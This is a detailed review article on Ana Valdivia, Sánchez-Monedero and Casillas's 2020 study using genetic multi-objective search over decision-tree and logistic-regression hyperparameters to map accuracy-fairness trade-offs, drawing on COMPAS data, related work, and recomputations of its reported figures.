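# Ana Valdivia's early research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in machine learning

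## The problem before 2020: fairness as a limit on accuracy

In *How fair can we go in machine learning?* (2020), Ana Valdivia, Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Jorge Casillas asked how equally a machine-learning model can treat different groups of people, and how much accuracy its designers must give up to achieve this. Valdivia worked at the consultancy Trilateral Research in London when they posted the preprint in June 2020. She was at the Department of War Studies at King's College London by the time the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems* published an extended version in 2021. Sánchez-Monedero was at the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, and Casillas was a computer scientist at the University of Granada.

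The models are classifiers, which sort cases into two classes by predicting, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. Researchers compare a classifier's results across groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race or age. A classifier can be right about equally often for two groups and still make a different kind of mistake about each, as in the standard example from Broward County, Florida.

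### COMPAS and the false-positive rate

COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. At the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. They treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years. That left 7,214 people with a long enough record, and the counts for the two largest groups came out like this:

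| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, had a medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier marks positive. Here it is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score, and it was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was higher for white defendants.

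ProPublica published the findings in *Machine Bias*. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote a rejoinder to the "much-heralded" report, as they called it, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The findings could be disputed because, as the last row of the table shows, a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one. COMPAS does reasonably well on that definition of fairness.

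When two groups reoffend at different rates, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness at once. Its scores cannot have the same meaning in both groups if its false-positive and false-negative rates are also equal. In ProPublica's counts, about 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with about 39% of white defendants. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) cites results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues on this conflict, and mentions an exception for a "dumb" classifier that puts everyone in one class.

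So someone has to choose which errors to equalise. Zafar and colleagues base the choice on the harm each error does. They suggest that in pretrial decisions it may be worse to jail an innocent person than to release a guilty one, so the false-positive rate matters more. For loans they would look at false negatives, because these deny credit to people who would have repaid. They call a difference in error rates between groups "disparate mistreatment", and they recommend the notion for settings where one can find out afterwards whether a decision was right. Broward County only partly fits that description, because its records show arrests rather than offences.

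### Two numbers for each model

Valdivia and colleagues used the false-positive version of this idea. They measured unfairness as the absolute difference between two groups' false-positive rates, so 0 is best. For example, if two groups each contain 100 people, none of whom will reoffend, and a classifier flags 20 people in one group and 10 in the other, the rates are 0.20 and 0.10 and the unfairness is 0.10.

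For COMPAS, ProPublica's counts give an unfairness of 0.21 between black and white defendants, but the figure depends on the choice of groups. Valdivia and colleagues divided defendants into Caucasian and everyone else, which gives only 0.14 on the same counts. Hispanic, Asian and other defendants had a false-positive rate of about 19%, and grouping them with black defendants lowers the combined group's average.

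For accuracy they used the G-mean error, which combines two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier catches, and the true-negative rate is the share of actual negatives that it clears. The error is

1 − √(true-positive rate × true-negative rate),

and again 0 is best. With a true-positive rate of 0.64 and a true-negative rate of 0.81, the product is 0.5184, its square root is 0.72, and the error is 0.28. COMPAS itself comes out at about 0.35 on ProPublica's overall counts.

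A classifier can have high accuracy even if it misses every positive case. In the 2020 work's data set on violent reoffending, only 775 of 4,743 people are positives, so a classifier that flags nobody would be right 84% of the time. Its true-positive rate would be zero, so the product of its true-positive and true-negative rates would also be zero, and its G-mean error would be 1, the worst possible value.

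The same useless classifier has a perfect fairness score. It flags nobody, so the false-positive rate is zero in both groups and there is no gap between them. A classifier that flags everybody also has an unfairness of 0 and an error of 1. A model that wrongly flags 40 of every 100 harmless people in each group has an unfairness of 0 too, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that few people suffer. The measure only makes sense next to a measure of accuracy, which is why the research treated the two as a pair.

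When each model has two scores, "best" no longer has an obvious meaning. Suppose a designer has three models, with error written first and unfairness second: A (0.30, 0.10), B (0.33, 0.05) and C (0.34, 0.08). B has lower error and lower unfairness than C, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to pick C. In optimisation terms, B dominates C, meaning B is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

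Neither A nor B dominates the other. Moving from A to B halves the unfairness but adds 0.03 to the error. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a missed reoffender, which the two numbers don't measure. A and B therefore both lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates. Along the front, one objective improves only if another worsens.

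### Setting the limit first

By 2020 researchers had many ways to make a classifier fairer, and Valdivia and colleagues sort them by when they are applied. Some methods change the data before training. Kamiran and Calders, for example, gave some training examples more weight than others, or relabelled examples close to the decision boundary. Other methods correct a trained model's output without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues set a different cutoff for each group. Their approach requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and Zafar and colleagues note that privacy or discrimination law may rule that out.

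The remaining family of methods changes the training itself, and Valdivia and her co-authors directed their 2020 criticism at these methods. Training normally means searching for the model with the least error. These methods add the condition that the model must also be fair to some stated degree. In the method by Zafar and colleagues, the user picks a small number ε, and the search is for the most accurate model whose error rates differ between groups by no more than ε.

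That problem is hard to solve exactly, since the fairness condition is not convex and a search can stop at an answer that is only locally best. They therefore replaced the condition with a tractable stand-in, the covariance between group membership and how far misclassified people lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the covariance is near zero, the mistakes do not fall more heavily on either group. On their synthetic and real data, the stand-in removed disparities, often with a small loss of accuracy.

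Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a more general route. They also minimise error subject to fairness limits, but they treat the learning algorithm as a black box and can handle many definitions of fairness, equal false-positive rates among them. The procedure works like a game with two players:

1. One player sets a price on each violation of the fairness limits.
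2. The other converts those prices into costs for individual mistakes and trains the best classifier it can under them.
3. The prices go up where the new classifier breaks a limit, and training starts again.
4. The rounds stop when neither player could gain much by changing course.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and a classifier drawn at random from it decides each case. Randomising can give better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier in the family, but two identical defendants could get different answers. Where that is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler search over a grid of fairness penalties. This search returns an ordinary classifier but is practical only when there are few groups.

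They tested the method on four data sets, including ProPublica's. In most cases they could remove much or all of the disparity with little effect on error. The clearest exception was a Dutch census data set, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation and the protected attribute was gender. The amount of accuracy lost to fairness evidently depended on the problem, and there was already a theory of why.

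### What fairness has to cost

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, studied the highest accuracy a classifier could reach at a given level of fairness. They had set out the argument a year earlier in a preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). They assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities behind the data, so any remaining loss of accuracy comes from the problem itself and no better algorithm can avoid it.

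Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule is simple. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x is a true positive. The rule marks the person positive when η(x) exceeds a cutoff c. Now suppose the designer also wants similar shares of positive predictions in both groups, the criterion that researchers call demographic parity. Menon and Williamson prove that the best rule then marks a person positive when

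η(x) − c − λ(η̄(x) − c̄) > 0.

Here η̄(x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to a given group, c̄ is a second cutoff, and λ sets how much fairness counts. If λ is zero, the rule is the same as the old one. If λ is positive, the threshold is higher for people whose features suggest they belong to that group and lower for everyone else.

From this they derive what they call the fairness frontier, a curve showing the smallest possible loss of performance at each required level of fairness. The loss is zero up to the level of fairness that the most accurate classifier already has, and then it rises. For the main measures they study, the curve is convex, so each further step of equal size towards fairness reduces performance by at least as much as the one before.

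The length of the flat stretch depends on what they call alignment, roughly the extent to which the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. In one of their illustrations, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and everyone above 0 is a positive case. If one group consists of exactly the people above 0, the most accurate classifier accepts all of that group and none of the other, and any step towards equal acceptance reduces accuracy. If the group consists only of the people above 0.5, the same classifier accepts all of them and a third of everyone else. The difference in acceptance rates is then two thirds instead of 1, with no loss of accuracy.

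This theory uses two fairness criteria, demographic parity and equal true-positive rates, whereas Valdivia and colleagues measured false positives. The difference matters less than it may seem, because swapping the names of the two classes turns equal true-positive rates into equal false-positive rates. The theory also doesn't cover how well a real algorithm will do with a few thousand records.

Valdivia and colleagues cite Menon and Williamson's result as showing an "unavoidable tradeoff" between accuracy and fairness. This slightly overstates the result, which is that fairness can be increased up to a point without reducing accuracy, and that this point depends on the data. Research on the frontier continues, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) characterises it using information theory.

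### The objection to a single answer

If the accuracy lost by making a model fairer differs from one data set to the next, a designer who fixes the fairness limit in advance is guessing. Valdivia and colleagues made this complaint in 2020. A method with a fixed constraint returns a model whose degree of fairness may not suit the problem, without showing decision-makers the alternatives. In the small example above, an official who demands an unfairness of at most 0.05 gets model B, but does not learn that model A exists or how much accuracy was lost by setting that limit.

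The complaint seems right about common practice but less fair to the methods themselves. Agarwal and colleagues ran their procedure for a series of limits from 0.001 to 0.1, and the classifiers it produced followed the Pareto front on the training data. Menon and Williamson pointed out that their rule lets one move along the curve by changing λ, without retraining. Someone could therefore have traced the range of choices before 2020, one setting at a time.

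Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas wanted a single run to return many models spread along the Pareto front, covering the range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They proposed a genetic search over the settings chosen before a model is trained, which should work for any pair of measures and with an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied multi-objective optimisation to fairness in machine learning.

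## How the method searches for the Pareto front

Valdivia and colleagues searched over hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. A decision tree, for example, classifies people by applying a series of tests to their data, and one hyperparameter limits how many tests it can apply in a row. Different settings produce different models from the same training data, and some of these models treat two groups more equally than others. The method trains thousands of models, measures the error and unfairness of each, and derives new settings from the settings of the best models.

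### Five settings per model

The journal version covers decision trees and logistic regression, a model that gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For either kind of model, a candidate in the search is a set of five hyperparameters:

| Decision tree | Range | Logistic regression | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for choosing a split | Gini index or entropy | Maximum number of training iterations | 20 to 200 |
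| Maximum depth | 1 to D | Tolerance for stopping early | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Fewest cases a node needs before it can split | 2 to the size of the training set | Regularisation parameter | 0.001 to 100,000 |
| Maximum number of leaves | 1 to L | Mix of two penalties, L1 and L2 | 0 to 1 |
| Weight of the positive class | 0 to 1 | Weight of the positive class | 0 to 1 |

The Gini index and entropy both measure how mixed the two classes are within a branch. Regularisation penalises large feature weights to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely.

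The limits D and L depend on the data set. The first candidate is a tree with default settings and no cap on its size. Its depth and number of leaves (the end points of its branches) become D and L, the caps for every later tree. The second candidate combines those caps with entropy, and the method draws the rest at random. For logistic regression, the first two candidates have default settings with one type of penalty each, and the rest are random.

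None of these settings refers to race, age or any other protected attribute. The class weight probably has the most direct effect on unfairness. If the positive class has a lower weight, a model flags fewer people, so it makes fewer false positives and more false negatives. Fewer false positives leave less room for a gap between the groups.

Of the five logistic regression settings in the table, only three define the objective the model is trained to optimize, because the other two just determine when training stops.

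### One generation

The method first divides the data at random. It uses 56.25% for learning, 18.75% for validation and 25% for a final test. The search then runs as follows:

1. For each of 50 candidates, train a model on the learning data and compute its error and unfairness on the validation data.
2. Rank the 50 models, and choose parents among them with a preference for the better ones.
3. Create 50 new candidates from the parents' settings, then train and score those models too.
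4. Pool the 100 old and new candidates, keep the best 50, and return to step 2.

The ranking comes from NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. The first rank contains every model that no other model dominates. The second rank contains the models that are undominated once the first rank is removed, and so on. In the earlier example with three models, A and B would be in the first rank and C in the second.

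Ranks alone don't always fill exactly 50 places. Suppose that 35 of the 100 models are in the first rank and 25 in the second. All 35 survive, and the algorithm chooses 15 of the next 25 by crowding distance, which measures how far a model is from its neighbours in error and unfairness. Models with more space around them survive, which keeps the population spread out along the front.

After 300 generations, the method returns the undominated models and scores them on the test data, which it has not used until then. One run trains about 15,000 models. Valdivia and colleagues ran the method ten times on each data set, with a new random split each time.

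New settings can come from mutation or crossover. Mutation affects a child with probability 0.3. It picks one of the five hyperparameters at random and shifts its value by a random amount, whose distribution depends on another parameter, set to 5.

Crossover is supposed to combine two parents, but the published rule, read literally, never blends their values. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than the crossover probability, the children receive their parents' values unchanged. Otherwise they receive values in between, so parents with maximum depths of 4 and 10 might have children with depths of 6 and 8. The crossover probability is 1, so the random number never exceeds it. Mutation would therefore be the only source of new settings, and about 35 of the 50 children in each generation would be copies of their parents.

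Perhaps the two cases are in the wrong order, since a crossover probability is normally the chance that parents' values will mix. It is unclear from the published description which rule the experiments followed. The description is also inconsistent about the class weight, which should lie between 0 and 1, but Valdivia and colleagues later report that weights of 3 to 5 gave fairer trees.

### Why the fairness measure can be almost anything

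Many training methods use gradients. They calculate how a tiny change in the model would alter the score, then adjust the model in the direction that improves it. A false-positive rate doesn't suit this approach because it is based on a count. A tiny change usually moves nobody across the decision boundary, so the rate stays the same until someone crosses, and then it jumps.

Gradient methods need a smooth stand-in for the fairness measure, such as the covariance that Zafar and colleagues used. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) proposed another based on the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that can approximate a sudden step. They showed on a toy data set that some older stand-ins follow the true measure poorly, so a model can appear fair by the stand-in and still be unfair.

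A genetic search only needs to compare finished models, so Valdivia and colleagues could compute the actual gap in false-positive rates, and could have replaced it with any other numerical measure. For the same reason, they didn't need to modify the learning algorithms. They used the standard decision tree and logistic regression from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and the search only supplied settings and evaluated the predictions.

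This indirect control caused a problem with trees, because different settings can produce the same tree. If a tree stops growing at depth 8, maximum depths of 10 and 15 give the same result. Such candidates have identical scores, so neither dominates the other under the usual definition, and the search wastes time on settings that don't change the tree.

Valdivia and colleagues added two tie-breakers for decision trees. When two candidates have the same error and the same unfairness, the one whose tree has fewer leaves dominates the other, which slightly favors simpler trees. If the trees also have the same number of leaves, as identical trees do, the candidate with the lower cap on leaves dominates. Logistic regression uses ordinary dominance.

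### Earlier and simultaneous work

Valdivia and her co-authors wrongly believed that nobody had applied multi-objective optimisation to fairness in machine learning. In 2017 Quadrianto and Sharmanska had already used NSGA-II on ProPublica's data, in *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness*. They evolved a classifier's weights directly, with three objectives: classification loss, complexity, and a measure of how differently the classifier treated black and white defendants. Their search kept 500 candidates for 50 generations and used only mutation, so a search without crossover is at least workable.

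Quadrianto and Sharmanska also plotted the front with error on one axis and unfairness on the other, and simulated two decision-makers who each chose a model from it. In an argument very close to the one made in 2020, they said that researchers should return the whole front so that decision-makers can choose a point and be accountable for their choice.

In *Software Engineering for Fairness*, Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2019) had already tuned the hyperparameters of logistic regression and decision trees for four goals at once, two for performance and two for fairness. They tested their approach on census income data, German credit data and ProPublica's data, all of which Valdivia and her co-authors later used. Their search method, FLASH, trains small trees to predict how well untried settings would score, so it avoids training most of the models.

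That search changed almost nothing with decision trees. With logistic regression on the income data, it cut the difference in true-positive rates between men and women from 0.49 to 0.05, but the share of high earners that the model identified fell from 42% to 4%. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as minor damage, which is hard to accept because the tuned model is close to a useless classifier that flags nobody. They reported only one tuned model for each case, whereas a front would have shown the less drastic choices available.

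Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC*, did produce a Pareto front. They tuned a model made of many small decision trees to reduce both its error and the difference between its F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) for men and women. After each trial, their software used the results so far to predict which settings were worth trying next. The search needed only 120 trials, and users could pause it to focus on the part of the front that interested them.

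*Fairway* (2020), which appeared three months before the preprint, continued the FLASH approach by tuning logistic regression for the same four goals. The review *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) lists the two 2019 papers as early examples of multi-objective tuning for fairness.

The journal version of December 2020 cites none of these predecessors. Valdivia and her co-authors changed "the first methodology" in the preprint's abstract to "a novel methodology", but their conclusion still presents the work as the first with accuracy and fairness as the two objectives. The oversight may reflect how scattered the field was, with relevant papers in software engineering and automated machine learning. In September 2020 Padh and colleagues, who cited the preprint, also described multi-objective research on fairness as very sparse. Valdivia and her co-authors can claim a narrower contribution,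 a genetic search over the hyperparameters of simple, readable models that returns the front between the G-mean error and the gap in false-positive rates.

Researchers have continued to use this approach. La Cava (2023), in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, still found that most methods combine error and fairness into a single objective with an adjustable weight, and proposed optimising both directly. Casillas later worked with Villar on searches with many fairness objectives. More objectives make the final choice harder, and Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* that they also greatly increase the time and computation needed to get a representative set of solutions.

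### What the front can establish

The June 2020 preprint covered only decision trees, and its subtitle referred to "the boundaries of fairness in decision trees". The journal version added logistic regression and left the decision-tree results unchanged. It also corrects the preprint's description of the solutions the method returns from "optimal" to "suboptimal", but its conclusion still says that the method converges rapidly to optimal solutions.

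The front that the search finds is better described as suboptimal. Each model on it shows that a combination of error and unfairness is possible on the data used for scoring, but better models may exist. The search tries a limited number of settings, and even trying every setting would find only the trees that the learner can build. Standard tree software chooses one split at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment, so it never considers most possible trees. Valdivia and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce many of them.

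Padh and colleagues raised a related objection: for some algorithms, there may be no hyperparameters that do well on every objective. The comparison by Quadrianto and Sharmanska supports this objection. On ProPublica's data, an ordinary logistic regression had a gap in false-positive rates of about 0.16 between black and white defendants. Setting a separate cutoff for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do, reduced the gap to about 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. A search over the five settings in the table cannot set separate cutoffs, so its front can miss good models that another method finds easily, at least where decision-makers are allowed to use race.

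Padh and colleagues also objected that the method requires too much computation for large models. Chakraborty and colleagues timed a default logistic regression on the income data at 0.56 seconds. At that speed, training 15,000 models would take about two hours and twenty minutes, which is manageable. If each model were a neural network that took a day to train, the search would take about 41 years, unless many networks could be trained at the same time.

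A front can also look better than it is, because the search selects models that happen to do well on the validation data. The German credit data has only 1,000 records, so validation uses about 188 people, and the false-positive rates depend on the negative cases among them. Pfisterer and colleagues found the same problem with far more data. They list eleven models from their front, all with a difference in F1 scores of 0.023 or less on the validation data. On the test data, most of these models were more accurate than a model tuned for accuracy alone, but ten of the eleven had a larger difference in F1 scores than that model.

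Exact methods can prove that no better answer exists, though only for a restricted problem. Aghaei and colleagues expressed the search for a fair tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, for which a solver can provide this proof. Their method penalises discrimination, with a weight the user sets. In *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (2022), van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović instead used dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small parts of a tree and combines the answers, without examining every complete tree separately.

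A certificate that a tree is optimal applies only to the training data and to trees up to a fixed size. That size usually has to be small because the number of possible trees grows so quickly with depth, and a tree that is provably best on the training data can still do worse than another on new cases. The genetic search can handle much larger trees but cannot certify that they are optimal. Running an exact search and the genetic search, both limited to the same small tree size, would show how much the genetic search misses, but Valdivia and colleagues compared their models only with each other and with COMPAS.

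## What the experiments found, and what the tables show

Valdivia and colleagues ran the search on five public data sets that fairness researchers already used as benchmarks. They reduced each protected attribute to two groups, such as "white" and "not white".

| Data set | People | What the model predicts | Positive cases | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US, 1994) | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 a year | 7,841 | Race |
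| German | 1,000 | Credit risk | 300 | Age (under or over 25) |
| ProPublica | 7,214 | New arrest within two years | 3,251 | Race |
| ProPublica violent | 4,743 | New arrest for a violent crime within two years | 775 | Race |
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion in the New Haven fire department | 56 | Race |

Valdivia and colleagues left the Ricci dataset, which comes from a lawsuit over a promotion exam, out of most of their analysis because it was so easy that some models made no mistakes. They write that almost zero error therefore means an unfairness of almost 1, and their validation results for logistic regression start with an error of 0 and an unfairness of 1. This is impossible under their own definition, because a model without mistakes has no false positives in either group. The gap between the groups is therefore 0, and there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

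Perhaps the 1 is a default value that the code uses when a group has no negative cases and therefore no false-positive rate. This could happen because each validation set has only about 22 firefighters. The problem doesn't seem to extend to the ProPublica data, where the reported unfairness for COMPAS (0.125 on validation data and 0.148 on test data) is close to the 0.14 calculated from ProPublica's counts.

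### The percentages, recomputed

On the other four data sets, lower unfairness came with higher error for both kinds of classifier. To summarise ten runs, Valdivia and colleagues sorted each front from the most accurate model to the fairest and averaged the models at five positions along it. They then estimated how much accuracy was lost in making the models fairer by comparing the most accurate model with the one in the middle, or, for Adult, with the one a quarter of the way along.

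For decision trees on the ProPublica test data, the G-mean error rises from 0.33676 to 0.36223 and the unfairness falls from 0.12871 to 0.07011. The published summary gives these changes as an 8% loss of accuracy and a 54% improvement in fairness. The 8% is the relative rise in error, since 0.36223 / 0.33676 = 1.076. The 54% comes from 0.07011 / 0.12871 = 0.545, but that is the share of unfairness that remains, so unfairness fell by 46%.

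All eight comparisons contain the same slip:

| Test data | Error | Unfairness | Reported improvement | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, trees | 0.182 → 0.194 | 0.072 → 0.058 | 81% | 19% |
| German, trees | 0.324 → 0.355 | 0.170 → 0.113 | 66% | 34% |
| ProPublica, trees | 0.337 → 0.362 | 0.129 → 0.070 | 54% | 46% |
| ProPublica violent, trees | 0.332 → 0.374 | 0.103 → 0.055 | 53% | 47% |
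| Adult, logistic regression | 0.228 → 0.267 | 0.239 → 0.169 | 71% | 29% |
| German, logistic regression | 0.297 → 0.350 | 0.407 → 0.167 | 41% | 59% |
| ProPublica, logistic regression | 0.331 → 0.419 | 0.386 → 0.060 | 16% | 84% |
| ProPublica violent, logistic regression | 0.333 → 0.427 | 0.202 → 0.058 | 29% | 71% |

The corrected figures reverse the published result, in which trees seemed to gain more fairness than logistic regression on every data set. Even so, Valdivia and colleagues were right to prefer trees, because logistic regression starts from much less fair models and so has more unfairness to remove. On ProPublica, the most accurate logistic regression models have three times the gap of the most accurate trees.

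A better comparison holds the unfairness fixed. Interpolating between the published points gives the error that logistic regression needs in order to be as fair as the trees:

| Test data | Unfairness | Error, trees | Error, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.058 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| German | 0.113 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| ProPublica | 0.070 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ProPublica violent | 0.055 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

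On the ProPublica data, decision trees do better than logistic regression only at low unfairness. At a gap of about 0.09, both have an error of about 0.35. Valdivia and colleagues think trees do better because they can divide people more finely than logistic regression, which uses a single linear boundary, and so can spread false positives more evenly.

The models at the fairest end of the logistic regression fronts are of no practical use. Tossing a coin for each defendant would give true-positive and true-negative rates of 0.5, and so a G-mean error of 0.5, with no expected gap between groups. The fairest logistic regression models on ProPublica have an average error of 0.81. Even three quarters of the way along the front, the error is 0.54 and the gap is 0.04, so tossing a coin would be both more accurate and fairer. The search keeps such models because it compares them only with one another.

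### The comparison with COMPAS

Valdivia and colleagues also concluded that they could make COMPAS's predictions about 70% fairer without losing accuracy. On the test data, COMPAS has an error of 0.3476 and an unfairness of 0.1475. They interpolated along the tree front to the same error and got an unfairness of 0.0987. Unfairness therefore fell by 33%, and the reported 67% is again the share that remains. For violent reoffending, it fell from 0.1390 to 0.0992, a drop of 29%, not 71%. Removing about a third of the unfairness without increasing error would still be useful.

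They add that the improvement holds for every classifier. For logistic regression, this is true only on the validation data. On the test data, the same interpolation gives an unfairness of about 0.18 for ProPublica and 0.20 for violent reoffending, both worse than COMPAS. The ProPublica figure is uncertain because it depends on the most accurate logistic regression models, whose average unfairness jumps from 0.108 on validation data to 0.386 on test data. Except on Ricci, no other average rises by more than about 0.15, so the 0.386 may be a misprint. A lower number could put logistic regression ahead of COMPAS on ProPublica.

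The models also depend on COMPAS, the system they are compared with, because their twelve inputs include its score and its verbal risk label. In effect, they correct COMPAS using a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, so a county that stopped buying the scores could not run them. Race is also listed as an input, so the models may have used it directly.

### Bigger trees, and gaps that come back

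Valdivia and colleagues chose decision trees partly because people can read them, but the fairer trees were much larger. On ProPublica, the most accurate trees had about 50 leaves on average and the fairest had 467. On Adult, the number rose from 96 to 946. The search used records of about 4,060 people from the ProPublica data, so the fairest trees had roughly one leaf for every nine people. A lawyer could still trace the tests that led to one defendant's prediction, but nobody could understand the whole tree, which weakens the case for choosing trees for their transparency.

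Valdivia and her co-authors explain the growth in tree size by the finer divisions needed to equalise false positives, and they proposed making tree size a third objective in later work. Overfitting may also contribute, because very small leaves make it easier to find a tree whose false-positive gap happens to be close to zero on the validation data.

The fairest ProPublica trees had an average unfairness gap of 0.003 on the validation data, but 0.030 on new people in the test data. Some of the increase is probably noise. Each test set has about 990 people without a new arrest. If a classifier had a true false-positive rate of 30% in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.024 on a sample of that size, because the measure counts a difference in either direction. A test set this small can't confirm a gap of 0.003 and can hardly distinguish the fairest trees from perfectly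 fair ones.

This undermines Valdivia and colleagues' suggestion that others set fairness requirements using the "knee" of each front, the point after which a small gain in fairness means a large loss of accuracy. For trees on ProPublica, they put the knee at an unfairness of 0.026, measured on the validation data. On the test data, even the fairest trees average 0.030, so an official who adopted the knee as a requirement would be asking for more fairness than the method achieved.

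German, the smallest of the four data sets, has the same problem but worse, and its results vary widely from one random split to the next. Adult is large enough for the fronts to stay close together. On ProPublica, both error and unfairness kept falling through the 300 generations, so a longer search might have found a somewhat better front.

All the experiments used one protected attribute with two groups, and one measure of unfairness. The measure suits some of the data better than others. In the ProPublica data, a false positive is a person the model wrongly predicts will be arrested again. In Adult, it is a person the model wrongly classifies as a high earner, and whether that does any harm depends on what the prediction is used for.

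### Trouble with the benchmarks

Two of the four remaining data sets come from ProPublica's files, which contain an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. As a result, the general file includes 998 reoffenders who should have been dropped, which makes its count of reoffenders about 40% too high. Barenstein's correction lowers the file's reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

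The excess of reoffenders in the data does not affect COMPAS's false-positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. Its false-negative rates barely change. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore less affected than one might expect, although every model in the 2020 experiments was trained on data with too many reoffenders. The file on violent reoffending has the same fault.

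A more basic problem is that the files record arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who offends. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argued in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that this error is likely to differ by race, because policing differs from place to place. If police are more likely to arrest black people who reoffend, then more of the white people recorded as not reoffending did in fact reoffend, and false-positive rates that are equal in the data may be unequal in reality. The data also can't show what detained people would have done if released. Judges often depart from the scores, so a fairer score may not lead to fairer detention. Bao and colleagues concluded that such data are poorly suited to benchmarking.

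The other two data sets also have faults. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, notes that the loan applicants in German date from 1973 to 1975 and that the data include too many bad loans by design. Many researchers have also used German to compare men and women, although its coding makes it impossible to recover an applicant's sex. Valdivia and colleagues avoided this problem by using age. In Adult, accuracy and fairness are both very sensitive to the income threshold, which is arbitrarily set at $50,000.

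Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, went further and questioned whether models trained on these benchmarks are unfair. They trained about a hundred models on random resamples of the same training data and compared the predictions for each person. With random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) on the COMPAS data, the predictions were split almost evenly between the two outcomes for nearly a quarter of the people in the test set. The prediction for those people depends on which sample the model was trained on.

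When Cooper and colleagues looked at the average behaviour of many models, most of the unfairness disappeared. The results for German were close to fair, while Adult was one of two exceptions. For COMPAS, they found a gap in false-positive rates of only 2 to 3 percentage points between white and non-white defendants. Valdivia and colleagues found a gap of 13 points for their most accurate trees. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Cooper and colleagues kept race out of the inputs and their models wrongly flagged far fewer people than the COMPAS tool does, which leaves less room for a gap. But their objection applies to any front made of single models. A model may be on the front because of a lucky split of the data, and two models with almost the same scores may treat the same defendant differently.

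### Does fairness cost accuracy elsewhere?

In theory, requiring fairness can remove all of a classifier's accuracy advantage over giving everybody the same answer. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that this happens for some populations when a classifier must have equal true-positive rates in two groups.

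One of their examples, scaled up to 160 people, shows how this happens. Group A has 60 people with a 45% chance of being positive and 20 with a 75% chance. Group B has 40 people with a 75% chance and 40 with an 80% chance. The most accurate rule is to mark everyone positive except the 60 people in group A with a 45% chance. It classifies 110 people correctly on average, but identifies only 15 of the 42 expected positives in group A, compared with all 62 in group B.

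To equalise the two rates, the designer can either mark the 60 as positive too, or mark as negative many people in group B who are probably positive. The first option makes fewer errors, but it means marking everybody positive. That is correct for 104 people, and no rule with equal true-positive rates is correct for more.

This requires outcomes that the features can't fully predict. If they could, the most accurate classifier would make no mistakes and would be fair by this measure. Pinzón and colleagues prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), the journal version, characterises the populations for which fairness and useful accuracy are compatible. The theorem also concerns ordinary accuracy, while Valdivia and colleagues use the G-mean error. Marking everybody positive gives the worst possible G-mean error,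 so the theorem does not carry over directly to their fronts.

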